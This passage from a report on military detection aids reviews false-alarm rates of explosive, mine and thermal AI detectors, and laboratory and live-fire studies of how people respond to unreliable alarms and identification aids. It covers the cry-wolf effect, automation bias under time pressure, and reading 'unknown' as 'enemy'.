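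Fourteen of the 18 false alarms came from three places. A trolley stop beside a car repair shop produced five. One station produced six, but none when the team returned four days later. The team suspected that a freshly mown field above the station's air vents was the cause but did not confirm it. Because false alarms can cluster like this, a second swab at the same spot can repeat the first false alarm, and an average rate may fit few actual places. Before testing, the team had marked locations near exhaust fumes, cleaning cupboards and similar sources as likely trouble spots. These accounted for 31% of the tests and half of the false alarms, so the predictions were useful but missed the other half.

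One sample in ten carried explosive in this trial. If only one in 1,000 had, about one alarm in 18 would have been correct, assuming the same detection and false-alarm rates.

The trial included a good example of a nuisance alarm, though it came from police dogs. The dogs found the samples that the team had hidden in a locker room, but they also signalled at a desk where the team had been putting explosive on the handles a few minutes earlier. They had correctly detected residue, but no sample remained on the desk.

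Fixed equipment can do much better when detecting a single explosive. Takada, Nagano and colleagues tested walk-through gates at a train station and reported a false-alarm rate below 0.01% for TATP, based on 9,951 passengers. The gates analyse vapour with a mass spectrometer, which sorts ions by mass. Detecting RDX on a dirty door handle with a portable device is much harder.

Most figures for portable detectors come from the companies that sell them. Augustyniak and Szala (2025), in *Field Explosives Detectors*, reviewed about 80 models using data from manufacturers and distributors, who state detection limits so differently that the models are hard to compare. Only four of the models combine two independent techniques, which is the most direct protection against false alarms caused by a single harmless chemical. The standards body ASTM notes that the chemical background varies from place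 to place and affects a detector's response, so the default settings may be wrong for the site. Neither source gives a false-alarm rate from a combat zone. To measure one, a unit would have to swab vehicles it knows to be harmless and count the alarms.

### Mine and roadside-bomb detectors

A metal detector for mines sends out a changing magnetic field, which makes electric currents flow in buried metal, and detects the field those currents produce. Ground-penetrating radar sends radio waves into the soil and records reflections from anything with different electrical properties. The US Army's hand-held AN/PSS-14 uses both methods, and the Army's Husky vehicles can push a wide radar panel along a road ahead of a convoy. Shell fragments and cartridge cases set off the metal detector, while stones, roots and air pockets can show up on the radar. A false-alarm rate measured on a clean test lane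 will therefore be too low for ground that has been shelled.

Testers count false alarms on open ground per square metre or per kilometre, and the choice of unit can mislead. If a hand-held detector and a vehicle-mounted one each give one false alarm per 30 square metres, a soldier clearing a path one metre wide would stop every 30 metres, but a vehicle scanning a strip three metres wide would stop every 10 metres, or 100 times per kilometre. In Cazares's example convoy, the vehicles drive straight over any ground that gives no alarm, but a remote-controlled robot examines every alarm, so each false one holds up the convoy, possibly in view of an enemy.

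Cazares gives no measured rates for such detectors. Auganix's *US Army using Augmented Reality overlays in its research* (2021) describes a large Army field test of radar, laser scanners and cameras for finding roadside bombs. The researchers placed 625 objects, including explosive hazards, imitation clutter and calibration targets, along a seven-kilometre track. They assessed detection probability and false-alarm rate, but the published account gives neither figure. Those figures still would not show how many alerts would be real on an ordinary road, because the track had a planted object every 11 metres on average.

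### How heat cameras find a target, and when contrast fades

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, which increases with their temperature. The camera usually converts each reading to one of 256 brightness levels, and most cameras readjust the scale from frame to frame. A recognition program, trained on images in which people have marked the targets, uses only the shapes and contrast in this processed picture to draw boxes around what it identifies as targets. It can therefore miss a warm object if the surroundings are equally warm.

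This happens regularly because materials heat and cool at different rates. A parked vehicle's thin steel warms quickly in the morning sun and cools quickly in the evening, while soil and thick walls change temperature more slowly. Their temperatures typically match twice a day, often soon after sunrise and again around sunset. The vehicle can then almost disappear from the image, an effect engineers call thermal crossover. A running engine stays visible for longer, and a person may fade at a different time, such as a hot afternoon when the ground is close to skin temperature.

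Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, measured the effect of crossover on programs that detect small drones. Their main detector missed 65% of drones marked as affected by crossover and 38% of the others. More than half of the drones in the recordings had that mark. Miss rates also varied with the background, from 12% over water and 22% against sky to 68% in urban scenes. These conditions overlap, and Lenhard and colleagues could not fully separate the effects.

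Only 3% of the boxes in the same test were false, but the share would probably be higher for a sentry, who may watch for days without seeing a drone, because the recordings contain about one drone per frame. The test used about 70,000 frames, or some 47 minutes of video. If those frames also average one drone each, 3% comes to about 1,000 false boxes, though many will show the same object in successive frames. At anything like that rate, a sentry would see many false boxes even when the sky was empty. Another detector in the study missed 42% of drones instead of 54%, but 37% of its boxes were false.

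### Why classifiers lose accuracy on unfamiliar scenes

A recognition program learns whatever separates targets from background in its training images, including incidental features of the camera and the location. Lenhard and colleagues found that letters and numbers the camera had printed on the image could trigger false drone detections. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) points out that small infrared targets have so little distinct shape that programs easily come to rely on such cues. These cues stop working when the camera, distance or landscape changes.

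Researchers usually measure the loss with average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a program finds more targets and falls when it marks targets that aren't there. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) used US Army thermal video of vehicles driving in circles in a desert. They trained their program on vehicles 1 to 2.5 kilometres away and tested it at the same distances and at 3 kilometres. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a program to find vehicles in thermal images from drones and tested it on two collections not used in training. Lenhard and colleagues compared two cameras that had filmed the same drone flights.

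| What was new to the program | Score with matching training images | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Distance: 3 km (Safdar and colleagues) | 99.6 (at 1 to 2.5 km) | 37.7 |
| Places, from a similar viewpoint (Eker and colleagues) | 67.5 | 50.8 |
| Places, from a much lower flying height (Eker and colleagues) | 52.3 | 25.6 |
| Camera (Lenhard and colleagues) | 69.0 | 45.9 |

The three studies use different scoring rules, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Safdar and colleagues' 99.6 also makes their program look better than it is, because the Army database has only one one-minute video of each vehicle for each distance and time of day. The test frames came from the same videos as the training frames and must have looked much like them. At 3 kilometres the program found 44% of the vehicles, and about half of its identifications were wrong. It did worst on the pickup truck,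 where 72% were wrong. Safdar and colleagues suggest that a tank is easier because it is larger and gives off more heat.

The two rows from Eker and colleagues are a fairer comparison because both scores in a row come from the same test images. Their program scored 63.3 on images like those it was trained on, but only 25.6 at low flying height. Unfamiliarity explains only part of that drop. The low-height scenes are also harder, since the program reached only 52.3 on them even after training on thermal images from that collection.

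Part of the loss had nothing to do with heat. When Eker and colleagues added greyscale versions of colour photographs from the low-flying collection, the score rose from 25.6 to 33.7. When they used AI to turn the photographs into imitation thermal images, it rose to as much as 40.6. The photographs contain no temperatures, so the program must have gained from seeing the new viewpoint and surroundings. A unit with only daylight drone footage of an area could therefore use it to improve a thermal detector, provided somebody has time to mark the vehicles and retrain the program.

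Training on local images does not always give the best results, however. In Lenhard and colleagues' study, a program trained on a large and varied set of recordings scored 73.2 on a smaller set from Hamburg, while one trained on the Hamburg recordings scored 68.5. The Hamburg program scored only 29.1 on the varied set, against 74.7 for the program trained on that set. Among the programs trained elsewhere, the share of false boxes on the varied set reached 76%, up from 3%. Soldiers could hardly use a detector that is wrong three times out of four, and the screen might not show them that its error rate had risen.

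Comparable figures for military systems are mostly missing. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), a paper with US Army authors, states that current target classifiers perform poorly in complex, changing surroundings that training data cannot fully represent. The Army has since tried out target recognition on small drones with soldiers in California. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) quotes a squad leader who called it "a game changer" but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The Army had not yet fielded the system at that point.

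### Animals, fires, wrecks and decoys

A sheep or a dog gives off body heat much as a person does, and from far enough away it appears as a warm patch a few pixels across. A program trained on few images of animals has little basis for telling them from a crouching soldier. Movement can help an operator tell them apart, but it also makes detection harder for software. Lenhard and colleagues' detector missed 72% of the drones in scenes with several other moving objects, compared with 49% in other scenes.

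Fire can cause both false alerts and missed people. The detector may draw false boxes around flames and heated ground. A camera that rescales its picture to fit the flames also leaves fewer shades for everything cooler, so a person near the fire can fade into the background. Lenhard and colleagues recorded a similar failure, apparently caused by this automatic rescaling, in which the picture's contrast changed abruptly and the detector lost a drone that was still visible. A patrol leader should therefore put less trust in a screen without boxes when something is burning in view.

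A burnt-out vehicle can stay warm for hours and keep much of its shape. If the software marks it as a vehicle, the alert is a nuisance alarm because the label is correct but the vehicle is no longer a threat. On a road lined with wrecks, the software could score well on a test of vehicle recognition and still send a patrol dozens of unnecessary alerts. Testers would have to label the wrecks separately to count these alerts.

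Decoys differ from all of these because they are built to be detected. A wooden or inflatable vehicle with a heater inside can provide the shape and warmth that the software uses to identify vehicles. Camouflage is meant to prevent detection, and tests cover it only partly. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a set of 303 pictures of military vehicles under branches, netting or covers designed to work against several kinds of sensor. Most are close-up views in which the vehicle is still easy to see, so they test whether a program can tell similar vehicles apart, not whether it would detect a hidden one across a valley.

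The drivers in the Army's desert videos followed a set course, and Eker and colleagues' images showed ordinary traffic. Nobody in either was trying to fool a camera. An enemy who sets out twenty heated dummies in a wood raises the number of false alerts there the same evening, whatever the detector's false-alert rate was on its test range.

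## Laboratory experiments on false alarms, workload and time pressure

Equipment tests measure how often a detector is wrong, but not how people respond once they know it is often wrong. Psychologists have studied this mainly in experiments with students at computer screens. The experiments show fairly consistently that people respond more slowly or less often when many alarms are false, but the findings on time pressure conflict.

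### A main task, a gauge and an unreliable alarm

The usual experiment combines a demanding main task with a second task that people can neglect as long as they trust an alarm. In the 2006 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 32 students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target. They also had to monitor a gauge below the ball, which was deliberately hard to read, and press a key if its value went outside a permitted range. The value went out of range in half of the 30-second trials.

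One group of students had no alarm, and a second had a perfect alarm, a voice that spoke whenever the gauge went out of range. The third group's alarm caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students with imperfect alarms knew which error to expect.

The researchers measured compliance by how often and how quickly students reacted when the alarm went off. They measured reliance by how well students controlled the ball while the alarm was silent, because students who didn't trust the silence had to keep looking down at the gauge.

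### What false alarms and misses do to compliance and reliance

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance suggests that false alarms will lower only compliance and misses will lower only reliance. That would also be sensible, because if a detector never misses a threat, its false alarms are no reason to doubt it when it gives no alert.

As predicted, students whose alarm missed most failures controlled the ball worse than those with a perfect alarm, because they were watching the gauge. But when the alarm went off, they reacted in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the group with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds).

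False alarms harmed performance more than predicted. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to react to a true alarm, while students with no alarm noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds. The first group eventually responded to 93% of the true alarms, apparently after checking the gauge, but also accepted 35% of the false ones. Their control of the ball suffered even while the alarm was silent, although it never missed a failure. Overall, they distinguished failures from normal readings less well than the students with no alarm.

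Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons. A false alarm is easy to notice, so it may lower trust in the whole system, including trust that silence means nothing is wrong. People may also look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alarm faster. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, an earlier study by Dixon and Wickens, had pilots fly a simulated drone and search for targets while an alarm monitored the aircraft's gauges. False alarms seemed to affect both compliance and reliance, but the measurements were too coarse to be sure. A patrol leader might similarly glance at a quiet tablet every few seconds because it has given false alarms all morning, and watch the street less.

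Wickens and Colcombe found the opposite overall effect. Student pilots did a similar joystick task while an alert warned them of aircraft on a collision course. For one group of 12, the alert produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms. For another group of 12, it produced four false alarms for every miss. The second group reacted about a second more slowly in some conditions, a mild cry-wolf effect. But they were far better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, with a sensitivity of 3.38 against 1.89, and also did better on the joystick task.

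The two results are less contradictory than they look. About 70% of the alerts were real in Wickens and Colcombe's false-alarm-prone system, against 56% in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Wickens and Colcombe's system also missed fewer conflicts than the one it was compared with, whereas Dixon and colleagues compared theirs with a perfect alarm, which missed nothing. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the improvement. They think part of it came from the delay, since aircraft are easier to judge when they are closer together. Waiting would help much less with an attack drone that arrives in seconds. Wickens and Colcombe also warn against extending the result to systems in which well under half of the alerts are real, which would include most detectors on a battlefield.

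### Responding to some alarms and ignoring others

Getty and colleagues' 1995 experiment measured how reaction time changes with the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real. According to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), people mostly responded at once when this share was 39% or more, but were clearly slower when it was only 25%.

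Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, also in 1995, measured how often people answered alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. Only about 10% took an all-or-nothing approach, answering every alarm when 75% were real or none when 25% were.

Matching wastes information, even though it feels like a fair compromise. Suppose 30% of alarms are real and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time, while someone who answers a random 30% of them is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Matching also does worse when a miss is worse than a false alarm. On the quiet road in the cargo-scanner example, moving away on a random 15% of alarms would lose about 854 units, compared with 590 for always moving. A patrol leader who moves for some alarms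 and not others needs a reason for the choice, such as a sagging axle, because choosing at random can't beat the better of the two fixed rules, always moving or never moving.

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of truth rates in four experiments with 256 students. The students played operators in a chemical plant. They did sums to order supplies while containers passed a checkpoint, where a green light or a red alarm came on for each one. They had five seconds per container to send it for rework or let it pass. The alarm caught 80% of the bad containers but went off for 40% of the good ones. The five groups differed only in the share of bad containers, which meant that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their alarms were real. Each student practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the alarm's true error rates.

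In the first experiment, students could not check whether an alarm was real. By the second half, they answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were real, and nearly all when 70% or 90% were real. These averages resemble matching, but individual students differed widely. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Those with a mixed approach usually answered more alarms than matching would require, such as 66% when half were real.

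Students also trusted green lights too much when bad containers were common. In the 90% group, bad containers were so common that 59% of the green lights were wrong. Reworking every container would have been right 81% of the time, but only two of the ten students came close to doing so. A patrol in an area where bombs are common could make the same mistake if it treats a vehicle as safe because the detector gave no alert.

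Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding order to respond to every alarm when people can't check whether an alarm is real and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Airline pilots already have such an order for warnings of an imminent mid-air collision. The same reasoning would support a standing order to take cover whenever a drone detector beeps, but not an order to fire on every alert.

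### The 75% threshold

Wickens and Colcombe cite a common rule of thumb that an aid stops helping when its reliability drops below about 75%. Below that level, people may keep depending on the aid although they would do better without it. Dixon and colleagues' results fit the rule. Both of their imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials, and neither group using them detected failures better than the students without an alarm.

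The rule is easy to misapply because reliability here means the share of all the machine's judgements that are correct, including those where it raises no alarm. The cargo scanner in the earlier example classifies 95% of items correctly, yet only 15% of its alarms are real. A scanner that never raised an alarm would classify 99% correctly and find no bombs. The threshold comes from experiments in which the event to be detected was often present in about half of the trials, so it is little help in judging a detector on a street where one vehicle in a hundred holds a bomb.

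Laboratory aids also make more errors than many systems in use. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), a set of slides on highly automated aircraft, describes the roughly 30% error rate in previous experiments as unrealistically high. Researchers need frequent errors to collect enough data in an hour-long session. A participant who sees an error every minute may stay more alert to the next one than a soldier whose system has worked without error for weeks.

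### What people do when they can check

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues added a button that showed the heat distribution inside the container. A check took about eight seconds and always revealed the right answer, but students could not do sums during it. The third experiment required two readings instead of one, which raised the time to about 14 seconds. The fourth kept the eight-second check but added another task, in which students opened and closed valves in a fixed order to change the plant's coolant.

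The table gives the most common response to an alarm in each situation.

| Alarms that were real | No check possible | Check possible | Check possible, extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore | Check | Check |
| 50% | Mixed | Check | Check |
| 70% | Follow | Check | Follow |
| 90% | Follow | Follow | Follow |

The check almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Only two of the 32 students in the second experiment's 10% and 30% groups ignored more than half of their alarms, and neither ignored more than nine in ten. Students in the 10% group had the worst alarms but made the best decisions about them. They were right on 98% of alarms, while the 70% group was right on 82% because its students followed more alarms without looking.

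Manzey and colleagues had expected people to check most when an alarm was as likely to be true as false, and least when its chance of being true was 10% or 90%, because they could then be fairly sure either way. However, the students accepted a 10% chance of reworking a good container but not a 10% chance of passing a bad one, even though both errors lost them two points. They may have assumed, as people ordinarily do, that missing a fault in a chemical plant is worse, or they may have found it easier to excuse a mistake made by following an alarm.

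All this checking reduced the number of sums students completed. In the three groups with the least trustworthy alarms, they completed about 14 fewer per session than students in the first experiment, a loss of about 21 points. By checking, students in the 10% group got 98% of their decisions right, compared with the 90% they could have got by ignoring every alarm. With about 42 alarms per session, that gained them only about 13 points. This is a rough comparison between separate experiments, but it suggests that the 10% group would have scored higher by ignoring the alarm. In the 50% group, checking gained more than 75 points.

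Lengthening the check to 14 seconds made students check somewhat less often, but only three of 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. The extra task had a much larger effect. In the 10% group, students now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. In the 70% group, they followed most alarms without checking. Students with the extra task also checked green lights less often. When 7% of green lights were wrong, they checked only about 9% of green lights, compared with about 40% in the second experiment.

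So a check that takes six seconds longer may matter less than having something else to do. A patrol leader under fire has to watch the rifleman, direct the soldiers and talk on the radio, which is far more demanding than the experiment's sums and valves. Students with an extra task mostly ignored the alarms in the 10% group and mostly checked them in the 30% group. The 15% alarm on the pickup lies between the two, so the leader could easily do either. Delegating the check to a drone operator who isn't being shot at would remove the competing task, but making the check faster would not.

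These experiments probably make checking look better than it is in combat. Checking always gave the right answer, whereas a drone's view into a truck bed may show only a tarpaulin. The experiments may also exaggerate how readily people follow alarms, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge, because following one took only a click. Moving a patrol across a street takes much more effort, even when it isn't under fire.

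The students did not show the spillover that Dixon and colleagues found. In the second experiment, the group with 90% false alarms hardly ever checked a green light, so they showed no sign that frequent false alarms had undermined their trust in the detector's silence. This is possibly because checking took more effort than in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, where participants only had to glance at a gauge. The students had to abandon their sums for eight seconds. Soldiers who have no quick way to look for themselves may therefore lose trust in a detector's silence without showing it.

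### Analysts sorting intrusion alerts

People who screen warnings of computer break-ins spend nearly all their time checking doubtful alerts. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports a test with 52 volunteers, mostly recruited through computing courses and mailing lists. They played junior analysts who had to either pass each alert to a senior colleague or dismiss it. Each alert concerned a user who had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. A guide explained innocent causes, such as software that disguises a user's location. One group saw 25 real and 25 false alerts, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. The volunteers did not know these proportions and got no feedback.

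| | Half of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Passed-on alerts that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time per alert (mean) | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| All decisions correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |

Most of the drop from 80% to 33% follows from Bayes' rule, because the second group had many more false alerts to judge. If analysts with exactly the first group's skill had received the second group's alerts, about 31% of the alerts they passed on would have been real. The researchers suggest that the second group saw too few real attacks to learn what they looked like, but that group was hardly worse at judging an individual alert. The reported averages imply that analysts wrongly passed on about 28% of the false alerts in the first group and about 23% in the second.

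The extra time per alert is harder to explain. The analysts may have grown more careful, or false alerts may take longer to resolve than real ones, and the researchers did not separate the two. The study also does not rule out that people miss more threats when threats are very rare. It mentions Sawyer and Hancock's experiment on fraudulent emails, in which detection got worse only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

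About 14% of the second group's alerts were real, almost the same share as for the cargo scanner. People handled them reasonably well in a quiet room with no deadline, but they needed more than 20 seconds for each one. Someone at a headquarters could work through a patrol's alerts this way, but a patrol leader in a firefight could not.

### Does time pressure increase automation bias?

People follow wrong advice even without a special deadline. Loft (2023) found in *Automated decision aids* that people made more errors in an air traffic task when the aid was wrong than when they worked without one. A common claim is that hurry makes this worse.

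Time pressure increases automation bias only if hurried people defer to a machine more than their own loss of accuracy justifies. A person judges an image less accurately in four seconds than in fifteen, so a machine whose accuracy stays the same deserves more weight. Evidence that hurried people follow machines more often is therefore not enough to show that the bias has increased.

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an aid. Those under time pressure followed the aid more, which improved the combined result when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes related work by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and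 did worse than the aid alone. Time pressure reduced this algorithm aversion, so people followed the aid and did at least as well as the aid alone.

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022), participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search an X-ray image of luggage. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either of two experiments, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The aid could reduce the harm done by time pressure, but only if its advice came after the person had made a judgement.

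Other researchers cite this study for opposite conclusions. *Stuck on Suggestions* lists it as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) uses it to support the idea that time pressure leads to too much reliance, because participants accepted many wrong recommendations. Both can happen in the same experiment, since someone can reject much of a good aid's correct advice and still accept many of its mistakes.

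Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024) that supports the common claim more directly. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice on which unmanned vehicles to assign to missions, and they caught fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds per decision than when they had 25.

*Stuck on Suggestions* distinguishes how often automation bias occurs from how large the resulting errors are. Twenty-eight pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of a 25% cutoff that matters for genetic testing.

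Participants abandoned a correct first judgement and sided with a wrong AI equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 decisions (about 7%) in each condition. This automation-bias rate would be higher if the researchers had counted only decisions in which the error was possible, because most of the 560 decisions did not combine a correct first judgement with a wrong AI estimate. When the error occurred, the final estimate was off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, the researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

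The countdown made the participants rely more on the AI. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Some of this shift was probably justified, because the experts were less accurate on their own under the countdown. Their average error when working alone was 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it, compared with 11.7 and 12.2 when they had the AI. The hurried experts were therefore more accurate on average with the AI than without it, even though some of its mistakes pushed their estimates further off.

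These studies suggest that time pressure often makes people follow a machine more, and that whether this helps depends mainly on how good the machine is compared with a hurried human. For the patrol leader, this favours a quick look at the courtyard gate before reading the tablet's label, as in the only arrangement that helped in Rieger and Manzey's experiments. This doesn't apply to the explosives alarm, because the leader can't see residue and so can't judge it independently. Looking first would also be dangerous with a drone detector that gives only a few seconds' warning.

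Salatino and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a combat decision. They asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone pilots and decide whether to attack a group of enemies, with 4 or 15 seconds per decision and with or without AI advice. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios in which an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those in which it was clearly wrong, and 60% of those in which a military gain came with possible harm to civilians or infrastructure. The researchers report no effect of time pressure or AI advice on how often participants attacked. Participants felt less responsible with AI advice, rating their responsibility at 69 instead of 75 on a scale from −100 to 100. The shorter deadline lowered the rating from 73 to 71.

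Salatino and colleagues argue that the lower responsibility ratings under time pressure support the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But people can feel less responsible without following wrong advice, and the researchers do not report how often participants accepted the AI's mistakes. Shooting tasks, in which people decide whether a figure on a screen is a friend or an enemy, measure those mistakes more directly.

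Laboratory experiments can't reproduce mortal danger. A countdown shortens the time to think, but it doesn't make anyone afraid of dying or of killing a friend. Participants in these experiments stood to lose bonus points at most, and in Salatino and colleagues' task, an officer who ran out of time was shown the next scenario. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that high stress pushes people from deliberate towards intuitive decisions. That doesn't settle which way a frightened soldier would err, since a soldier acting on intuition might drop to the ground at every alert or forget about the detector.

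## Experiments on shooting decisions with imperfect identification aids

Before software could label a figure on a screen as a likely gunman, armies tried to prevent friendly fire with devices that recognise their own side. American and Canadian researchers tested imitations of these devices from about 2001. In most of their experiments, a participant who misread the device could shoot a friend. Later experiments gave military personnel AI advice on targets instead. The older studies remain useful because they clearly show the mistake of treating the lack of a friendly signal as a sign of an enemy.

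### How an aid recognises a friend

Friendly fire killed 35 Americans and wounded 72 in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003). American forces had marked their vehicles and soldiers with special lights and reflective tape, but these markings also helped the enemy find them. The Army then began to develop identification aids that signal only when another friendly soldier queries them.

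The infantry version has a laser on the rifle and a radio transponder on the helmet. The shooter aims a coded laser signal at a figure. A working transponder on the figure's helmet sends back a coded reply, and the shooter's device indicates "friend". Without a valid reply, it indicates "unknown". A similar system for vehicles sent its query whenever the gunner used the laser rangefinder and gave the answer in less than a second (Bryant and Smith, 2011, *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*).

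Neither system can indicate "enemy", because enemies do not carry the transponder. "Unknown" can therefore mean a gunman, a farmer, a friendly soldier whose transponder has a flat battery or a broken antenna, or an ally whose army never bought the equipment. Kogler cites an estimate that the infantry hardware was nearly 99% reliable. But if only half of the friendly soldiers in an area wear a transponder, even flawless hardware will identify only half of them.

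### Why "unknown" does not mean "enemy"

A miss by an identification aid can make a soldier shoot, whereas a miss by an explosives detector makes people relax when they should act. Reading "unknown" as "enemy" is an unusual form of automation bias, because the output correctly indicates that the device has no information about the figure.

How much "unknown" reveals depends on who is in view. The table compares the targets on Kogler's shooting range with an invented village street.

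| | Shooting range | Village street |
|---|---|---|
| In view | 10 enemies, 5 friends | 5 enemies, 10 friends, 85 civilians |
| Chance that a target is an enemy, before the query | 67% | 5% |
| After "unknown", if the aid recognises 60% of friends | 83% | 5.3% |
| After "unknown", if the aid recognises every friend | 100% | 5.6% |

On the range, where there are no civilians, an "unknown" result is evidence that the target is an enemy, and it is conclusive if the aid is perfect. But in the village, the same result is almost worthless even from a perfect aid, because civilians, like enemies, never reply to it.

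If killing a friend or a civilian is ten times as bad as letting an enemy go, a soldier should shoot only if the target is at least ten times as likely to be an enemy as not. On the range, what the soldier sees has to favour an enemy by 5 to 1 without an aid, but only by 2 to 1 after the 60% aid responds "unknown". In the village, what the soldier sees has to favour an enemy by 190 to 1 without an aid, and still by 170 to 1 after a perfect aid responds "unknown".

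The reply "friend" is far more informative than "unknown", unless the enemy has captured a transponder or learned to imitate its signal. A sensible rule for the village is therefore to hold fire after "friend" and to treat "unknown" as if there had been no query. Suppose a soldier without an aid would shoot at 20% of friends. With an aid that recognises 60% of friends, a soldier who follows this rule will shoot at 8% of them, less than half as many as without the aid, while one who shoots at every "unknown" will shoot at 40%, twice as many.

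If someone steps out of a courtyard gate and a patrol's identification aid shows "unknown", the patrol leader learns little more than that the person is probably not a fellow soldier with a working transponder. Whether the person is carrying a weapon matters far more.

### Following an aid that is often wrong

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, tested how closely people follow a fallible aid. They showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base in Oklahoma, and asked whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The rate of misuse (relying on the aid too much) was 27%, compared with 13% for disuse (relying on it too little). Misuse was more common than disuse at all three levels of accuracy.

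With the 90% aid, some of this misuse may reflect sensible deference to a machine that was usually right. Misuse also exceeded disuse when the aid was right only 60% of the time, which is a stronger sign of automation bias. According to Kogler's account of the study, the students did not seem especially sensitive to the aid's reliability. The misuse rate may still exaggerate the aid's influence, because when the aid misses a hidden soldier, a student who would have overlooked him anyway makes the same error.

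This aid searched for soldiers but did not distinguish friends from enemies, so the study shows how people defer to a machine but not how they interpret "unknown". The students also viewed slides in safety. Dzindolet and colleagues encouraged others to repeat the work in a more realistic and stressful setting, and Kogler followed this suggestion using live ammunition.

### Military police on a live-fire range

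Kogler's 12 participants were military police aged 19 to 25 at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Each fired an M16 rifle at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. The targets differed only in their camouflage. Five wore the American pattern of the time and ten wore "tiger stripe", a Vietnam-era pattern. Each target stayed up for three or four seconds unless the soldier hit it. The soldiers had orders to shoot any enemy target on sight.

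A switch on the rifle imitated the laser query, and a headset played "friend" or "unknown". Each soldier fired without an aid, with an aid that recognised all five friends, and with one that recognised three of the five. The less reliable aid gave "unknown" for the other two friends and for all ten enemies. Kogler also varied how well the soldiers could see, using goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. The darkest lenses were meant to approach conditions at dusk.

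The number of friends that soldiers shot at depended on both the aid and the goggles, as Kogler had expected. The two also interacted. Kogler had predicted that soldiers would depend on the aid more when they could see less, and would therefore shoot at more friends if the aid was unreliable. Depending on the aid more in the dark makes sense after the reply "friend", but not after "unknown", because dark lenses make the soldier's own view less informative without making "unknown" any more informative. On the odds above, a soldier who can't make out the camouflage lacks the 2-to-1 evidence needed to shoot, and should hold fire.

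Kogler also expected the query to delay the first shot, but found no practical increase in reaction time. The aid also had no significant effect on the number of enemies that soldiers missed. The experiment had only 12 soldiers, so it could have failed to detect a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that a query can be much quicker than the eight-second check in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant study. The query's weakness is that only one of its two possible answers is conclusive.

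Kogler's 60% aid was much better than the 60% aid in Dzindolet and colleagues' study. Kogler's figure is the share of friends that the aid recognised, while the other is the share of all the aid's judgements that were right. A soldier on Kogler's range who assumed every "unknown" was an enemy would have been right about 13 of the 15 targets, or 87%. A reliability figure alone can therefore mislead a soldier, who needs to know what share of the "unknown" answers come from friends or civilians. No manufacturer can print that share on the device, because it changes with the people in view.

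### Telling users how reliable the aid is

A Canadian research project tested whether telling people how reliable an aid is improves their decisions. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises the experiments, which included work by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands on a simulated rifle-mounted aid.

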